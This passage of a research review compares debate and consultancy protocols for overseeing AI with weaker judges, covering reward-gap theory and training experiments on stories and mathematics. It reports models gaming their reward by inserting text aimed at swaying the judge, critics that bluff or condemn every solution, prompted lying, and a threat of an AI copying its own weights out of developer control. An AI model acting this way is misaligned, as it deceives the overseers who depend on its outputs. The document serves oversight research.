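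Consultancy's low score is more surprising, since Propaganda also presents only one side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But they also told consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, while they gave models in Propaganda the debaters' instructions, which led those models to expect an opponent. Elasky and colleagues found in preliminary tests that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, so the different instructions may explain part of the difference in scores.

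The researchers also found that debaters with higher average scores had larger score differences, and took this as a sign that debate will keep working as models improve. Much of this trend follows from how the two measures are defined. In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, the two probabilities add up to 1, and the average score gives more weight to the answer that scores higher. The average score and the score difference therefore both rise when the judge becomes more confident in the truth.

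More questions and judges would not remove two limits. The models lied only because the prompts told them to, and a model trained to deceive might lie better. An average can also hide questions on which lying is rewarded more than honesty. If the reward gap is +0.5 on nine kinds of question and −0.5 on a tenth, the average is still +0.4, but a model that recognises the tenth kind will learn to answer it wrongly. The researchers recommend also measuring the worst case, since one piece of vulnerable code that passes review could be enough for an AI system to copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

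### What a consultant trained to convince would argue

Fabien Roger's case for open consultancy depends on the reward gap, although he doesn't use the term. In *Open consultancy*, the model's reward is the probability the judge gives to the side the model picked. After training, the supervisor takes the model's choice as the final answer and doesn't need the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts instead, because they wanted to know what feedback a consultant would get.

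Roger argues that this method can work even when single verdicts are almost worthless. In one of his examples, the judge can understand quotations only if they are in Spanish. Suppose 10% of the texts are in Spanish. A judge of debates would be right on those and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. But a consultant that doesn't know which language the judge reads does best by always arguing for the truth, in case the judge understands. After training, it would always choose the right answer, provided it knows the answers.

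A debate experimenter replied that training on debate would have the same benefit, because a model rewarded for winning debates would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win. Roger accepted this, and his post suggests a similar method, in which a model predicts who would win a debate and the supervisor uses the prediction as the answer. The comparison then depends on which protocol more reliably rewards true answers more than false ones.

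The critic doubted that truth has an advantage when the judge hears only one side, and gave √3 as an example. A model can argue plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept whichever argument they read. In a debate, the judge can at least compare the two arguments. Where the false answer is more convincing, a trained consultant that wants to deceive will be wrong every time, while a judge under assigned consultancy would still be right about half the time. Roger replied that nobody knows on which tasks this problem becomes serious.

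Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY after reinforcement learning, and a 50% chance that it would on GPQA. The open-role results don't settle either prediction, because Kenton and colleagues didn't train the consultant to convince anyone. In his comments on their work, Roger described open consultancy as a way of extracting what a model believes, not of catching its mistakes. He proposed training a consultant to be as convincing as possible and checking whether it starts to argue for answers it believes are wrong. A harder test would add a small bonus for bad answers, to see whether the incentive to be honest outweighs it.

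### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Roger's claim that a small advantage for the truth is enough has support from the theory of training with unreliable rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common training method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their simplest model, the share *p* of wrong answers changes at the rate

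d*p*/d*t* = −η(*J*/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)².

Here *t* is training time, η the learning rate, σ the spread of the rewards, and *J* the reward gap. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. At *J* = 0 their share stays the same on average. The initial share of wrong answers doesn't affect the direction of change, except that a model that never answers correctly has no correct answers to reinforce. The researchers trained a small model on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and as predicted, performance rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

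By this theory, both protocols in the invented example would eventually train the model to answer correctly, and debate would do so faster. But the theory treats the judge's errors as random for each kind of answer, whereas a model that learns what causes an error can cause that error on purpose.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, but learning can collapse when the model can learn to trigger wrong acceptances. In one experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. In another, a model judge tended to accept answers with a generic opening, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought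 Process:". Almost all the training studies in the review used models from the Qwen family, so other models may behave differently.

False acceptances and false rejections reduce the reward gap equally, but they harm training in different ways. Elasky and colleagues write that a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. Rad and colleagues found a modest difference even when errors were random. At a reward gap of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward.

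This favours debate in the invented example, where debate cuts the share of wrong answers the judge accepts from 70% to 45% but raises the share of correct answers it rejects from 10% to 20%. It also makes the fall in false acceptances in three of Elasky and colleagues' pairings more valuable than the gain in accuracy suggests. False rejections can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. Learning can also stall when a judge rejects correct answers across a whole subject.

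A reward gap measured before training may not last either. In one study covered by the review, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. That study involved no training, but a judge could also catch fewer wrong answers as the model it oversees improves during training. In the invented example, the judge initially accepts 70% of wrong answers under consultancy and 45% under debate. Consultancy would reward wrong answers more than correct ones if its rate rose above 90%, and debate would do so if its rate rose above 80%.

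## Experiments that train models with debate

A judge's mistakes can change once a model starts learning from the judge's verdicts, so the surest way to find out what a model learns from a protocol is to train one with it. Few researchers have done this. Some measure whether the judge becomes more accurate as the debaters get better at winning, while others measure whether the trained model gives more correct answers, which is what a developer wants from training.

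### Debaters trained to win on hidden stories

In the Claude 2 experiment at Anthropic, the experimenter trained the judge along with the debaters, so the judge's improvement doesn't show that better debaters helped it. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael instead kept the judge fixed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY questions whose stories the judge couldn't see.

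The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Before tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat.

At each turn of a two-turn debate, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same assigned answer. The researchers scored each speech by the judge's final confidence in that answer, and training made the model more likely to write speeches like the higher-scoring one. They trained consultants in the same way, but without an opponent. Neither kind of training used the correct answers.

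Both kinds of training made the models more persuasive. The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultants' success rate rose from 36% to 50%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with the better debaters but showed no trend with the better consultants. The paper gives a *p*-value below one in a million for the 4-point gain. The test set had only 433 questions, so the calculation presumably includes several debates per question.

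After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Consultants quoted 70% less, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned, in part, what worked on the training judge in particular.

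### How much the replies contributed

The same experiment added two stronger versions of assigned consultancy. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, in two separate sessions | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, written without seeing the other side | 75% |
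| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's confidence over the two sessions. Suppose a gullible judge is 90% confident in the correct answer after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and 80% confident in the wrong answer after hearing the other consultant. Under single consultancy, the judge is right in the first session and wrong in the second. Its average confidence in the correct answer is (90% + 20%)/2 = 55%, so the ensembled verdict is right.

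Debate beats single consultancy by 9 points. Double consultancy, which has no replies, beats single consultancy by 7. Replies may not explain all of the remaining 2 points, because the debaters were trained to persuade a judge against an opponent and the consultants were trained without one, so the debaters may have written better speeches.

Debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points on harder questions and by 0.3 on easier ones. Questions counted as harder if an early version of the debater chose the wrong answer to defend. Debaters' replies to each other could matter more on these questions, but the harder set had only about 150 questions. On the expert questions used by Jiang and colleagues, double consultancy beat debate by about 8 points, so debate's small advantage here may not carry over to other tasks.

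This experiment shows that training debaters can make a judge more accurate, but not that training with debate makes a model more truthful, because the debaters had to defend whichever answer they were assigned. The researchers also didn't measure how often the trained models would choose the correct answer.

### A mathematics model and its weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems and measured the model's own answers. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed. The judge and debaters saw the same problem, so they differed in capability but not in the information they were given. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

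They compared three formats, in which "proposer" and "critic" are two roles of the same model.

- **Solution alone.** The proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. This is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge's verdict is the reward.
- **Solution and critique.** The critic reads the solution and responds before the judge decides.
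- **Solution, critique and rebuttal.** The proposer also answers the critic.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each transcript. If six accepted the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained by getting a solution rejected, whether or not it was correct. Both players could reason in private, but critiques and rebuttals had a word limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 depending on the run.

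After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks lead the proposer to write correct solutions.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results. Their main measure of the judge was the Matthews correlation,

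(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)],

where *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepts and *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are correct. The judge first accepts 65 correct solutions and 12 wrong ones, so the proposer's average reward is 0.77 and the correlation between acceptance and correctness is 0.58. Later the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, which raises the average reward to 0.96 but lowers the correlation to 0.20. The researchers used this kind of fall in correlation to detect reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by doing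 the task better.

### Accuracy that rose and stayed up

When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising during training, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to add text aimed at influencing the judge. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

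With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer. The model's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. The table compares peak accuracy on held-out problems and includes a model trained directly on correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
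| Judge, solution alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. This share depends heavily on the single run trained on correct answers. If that run's true accuracy were 75.9%, debate would have closed about two thirds of the gap.

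Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. Counting whole training runs gives much weaker evidence. Even if all four debate runs had beaten all three runs without a critic, the two-sided *p*-value would be 2/35, or 0.057.

The more useful result is that accuracy didn't fall after the peak. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy is highest, so they can't stop training at that point.

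Slower learning may explain part of this stability. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train the model to write solutions. The same rise and fall might therefore take several times as many steps. They don't report slowing a run without a critic in the same way.

Slower learning doesn't so easily explain the higher peak, since it would delay the peak without raising it. The researchers also matched players from neighbouring stages of training and found that neither player improved consistently after about 40% of the steps. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts but didn't try to influence the judge in the ways seen without a critic. Debate probably did more than delay the problem, but a baseline that learns more slowly would test this directly.

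### A judge too weak to solve the problem

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer work out most answers itself.

Judging was most stable when the judge saw a critique and a rebuttal, less stable with only a critique, and least stable with the solution alone. The model's accuracy followed the same order, and adding a rebuttal nearly made up for weakening the judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

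This is some of the best evidence that replies can matter, since they added little on the stories or in the prompting experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

Differences in training speed again complicate the comparison, because only a third of each batch trained the model to write its first solution when there was a rebuttal, compared with half when there was only a critique. In the transcripts with only a critique, the critic mostly bluffed, and the weakened judge often believed it. The rebuttal brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics, but the proposer also became more aggressive.

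A further experiment suggests that the judge limited what the critic could achieve. The researchers froze the proposer and trained critics using the correct answers. Critics learned fairly well to classify solutions as correct or wrong, but improved only slowly when they were rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

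### Why prompting alone found smaller gains

Earlier tests of debate on mathematics used models that had not been trained to win. In these tests, debate gave the judge at most a small advantage over answering alone.

That advantage isn't directly comparable with the 2-point gain from training, which is in the model's accuracy, not the judge's. But the training curves suggest why testing before training can underestimate debate. At the start, the proposer hasn't yet learned what fools the judge, so the critic has little deception to expose. Later, a judge without a critic accepts many more bad solutions, and the difference between the two protocols grows.

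Khan and colleagues had seen an early sign of this when more persuasive arguments widened debate's lead over consultancy. The change in the judge's accuracy as arguments become more persuasive may predict the result of training better than the judge's initial accuracy does.

Tests run before training can also overestimate how well debate works, because training teaches the critic to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this happens by default with current models and protocols. Their word limits prevented it, but a short critique may leave out the explanation a judge needs to understand a subtle error.

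Instructions to be honest didn't prevent this behaviour. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely agreed with the proposer, because agreeing reduced its reward. Good behaviour from a prompted critic is therefore poor evidence that it will behave well after training.

The proposer also learned from the reward to ignore harmful instructions. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, though, because a model that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to correct.

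### Better answers from worse verdicts

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with open models. They trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model.

They compared judging from the solution alone with judging from two forms of debate. The shorter form had a solution and a critique. The longer one added a rebuttal and gave the critic the last word. As in the Google DeepMind experiment, they also trained a model directly on correct answers.

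With the weak judge, both forms of debate produced more accurate models than training on the solution alone, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the methods produced models of similar accuracy. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the longer debates, however, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge. The proposer's accuracy kept rising with both judges.

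This is possible because training depends on the reward gap, not on the judge's accuracy. Wells and colleagues compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the proposer is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 20% of its correct solutions and 5% of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is only

0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 35%,

but a correct solution still earns 15 points more than a wrong one.

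Kenton and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their weakened judge. When they told both players to mislead, the judge's verdicts were worse than in an ordinary debate, but the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

Relying on this would be risky. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* finds that learning can be brittle to both wrong verdicts and slight errors in the assumptions about the model. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every solution, correct and wrong ones would earn the same reward and learning would stop.

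Wells and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their curves come from one random seed, and they had spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than for the baseline. They also limited each turn to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. Kenton and colleagues think the limit was necessary because the model could already solve most of the problems. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to fit a solution into less space.

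### Whether the critic needs training

Training two players is slower and harder to keep stable than training one, so it matters whether the critic needs to be trained. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a fixed critic did no better than having the judge read only the solution. They concluded that training the critic was essential.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* suggests the opposite, though it only imitates training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then calculated what would happen if each player picked the best of several samples according to the judge, using more samples to imitate more training.

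The experiments used 28 questions from programming, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and proofs in the formal language Lean. Without a critic, selecting the programming solutions that the judge liked lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this. Letting the critic choose its most damaging critique made almost no further difference on any task. A rebuttal helped on programming and grid puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs.

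The researchers also gave the proposer extra thinking time to match the length of the debate. Debate still did better on programming and the grid puzzles, but not on Lean, where extra thinking time helped more than a critic did.

Both findings may be right. Training can teach a proposer a trick that works on every question, which selecting among finished samples can't do. Over thousands of attempts, a proposer might learn to get past a fixed critic that is good enough against an untrained opponent. Arcadia Alignment notes this limit of selection. It also doesn't rule out a small benefit from a better critic, because its estimates became noisier as selection increased.

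Training can also fail before either player learns anything useful. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried prover-estimator debate on QuALITY with models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without improving, and the prover hardly changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

The researchers attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theoretical incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They also list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards as likely causes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and because the prover barely changed, we can infer little about which behaviour the protocol would reward. The experiment does show that the protocol is hard to get working with small models.

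### The two rankings side by side

| Experiment | Judge's verdicts | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues, hidden stories | Most accurate with debate, narrowly ahead of double consultancy | Not measured |
| Kenton and colleagues, mathematics | Stayed reliable much longer with debate | Best with debate, by about 2 points at the peak |
| Wells and colleagues, mathematics, weaker judge | Became much worse during the longer debates | Better with debate, in one run |
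| Wells and colleagues, mathematics, equally strong judge | Nearly perfect at first, then gradually worse in the longer debates | No clear difference |

The results for judging and training agree most clearly in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge stayed more reliable with debate and the model ended up more accurate. Wells and colleagues found that, with the weaker judge, a protocol can improve the model even while the judge's verdicts get worse. If they had ranked protocols by the judge's accuracy late in training, they could have rejected one that was improving the model.

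Showing the judge two solutions may work less well in training than in judging. On the stories, double consultancy came within 2 points of debate. The nearest equivalent that Kenton and colleagues tried in training was to show the judge two solutions to a mathematics problem and reward the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw a single solution. This is only weak evidence that the ranking changes, because the test was preliminary and the two solutions could both be right or both be wrong, which never happens in double consultancy.

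Training may also change the type of error judges make. In the prompting experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics aimed to assess solutions accurately. They helped mainly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions, and judges rarely rejected correct ones. Both mathematics experiments instead rewarded critics whenever the judge rejected a solution, and in the one by Wells and colleagues, rejecting correct solutions became the judge's main mistake. No experiment has trained a proposer together with a critic rewarded for accuracy, and it isn't obvious how a developer would calculate that reward without known answers.

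Carro and colleagues worry about fully automated training because weaker model judges performed poorly in their study. The mathematics results partly address this worry, since training on a weaker model's verdicts did improve a stronger model. But the judge and the model it trained were closely related, and every answer was a number or expression that a program could check. A judge might find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when assessing a research plan or a long summary.

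None of these experiments rewarded a model for agreeing with the judge's unaided answer, so it remains untested whether the ranking of debate and direct questioning also reverses in training. Nor has anyone trained models with debate on hidden-passage tasks and measured how often they then choose the correct answer. It is therefore unknown whether debate improves training most on the tasks where it improves judging most.
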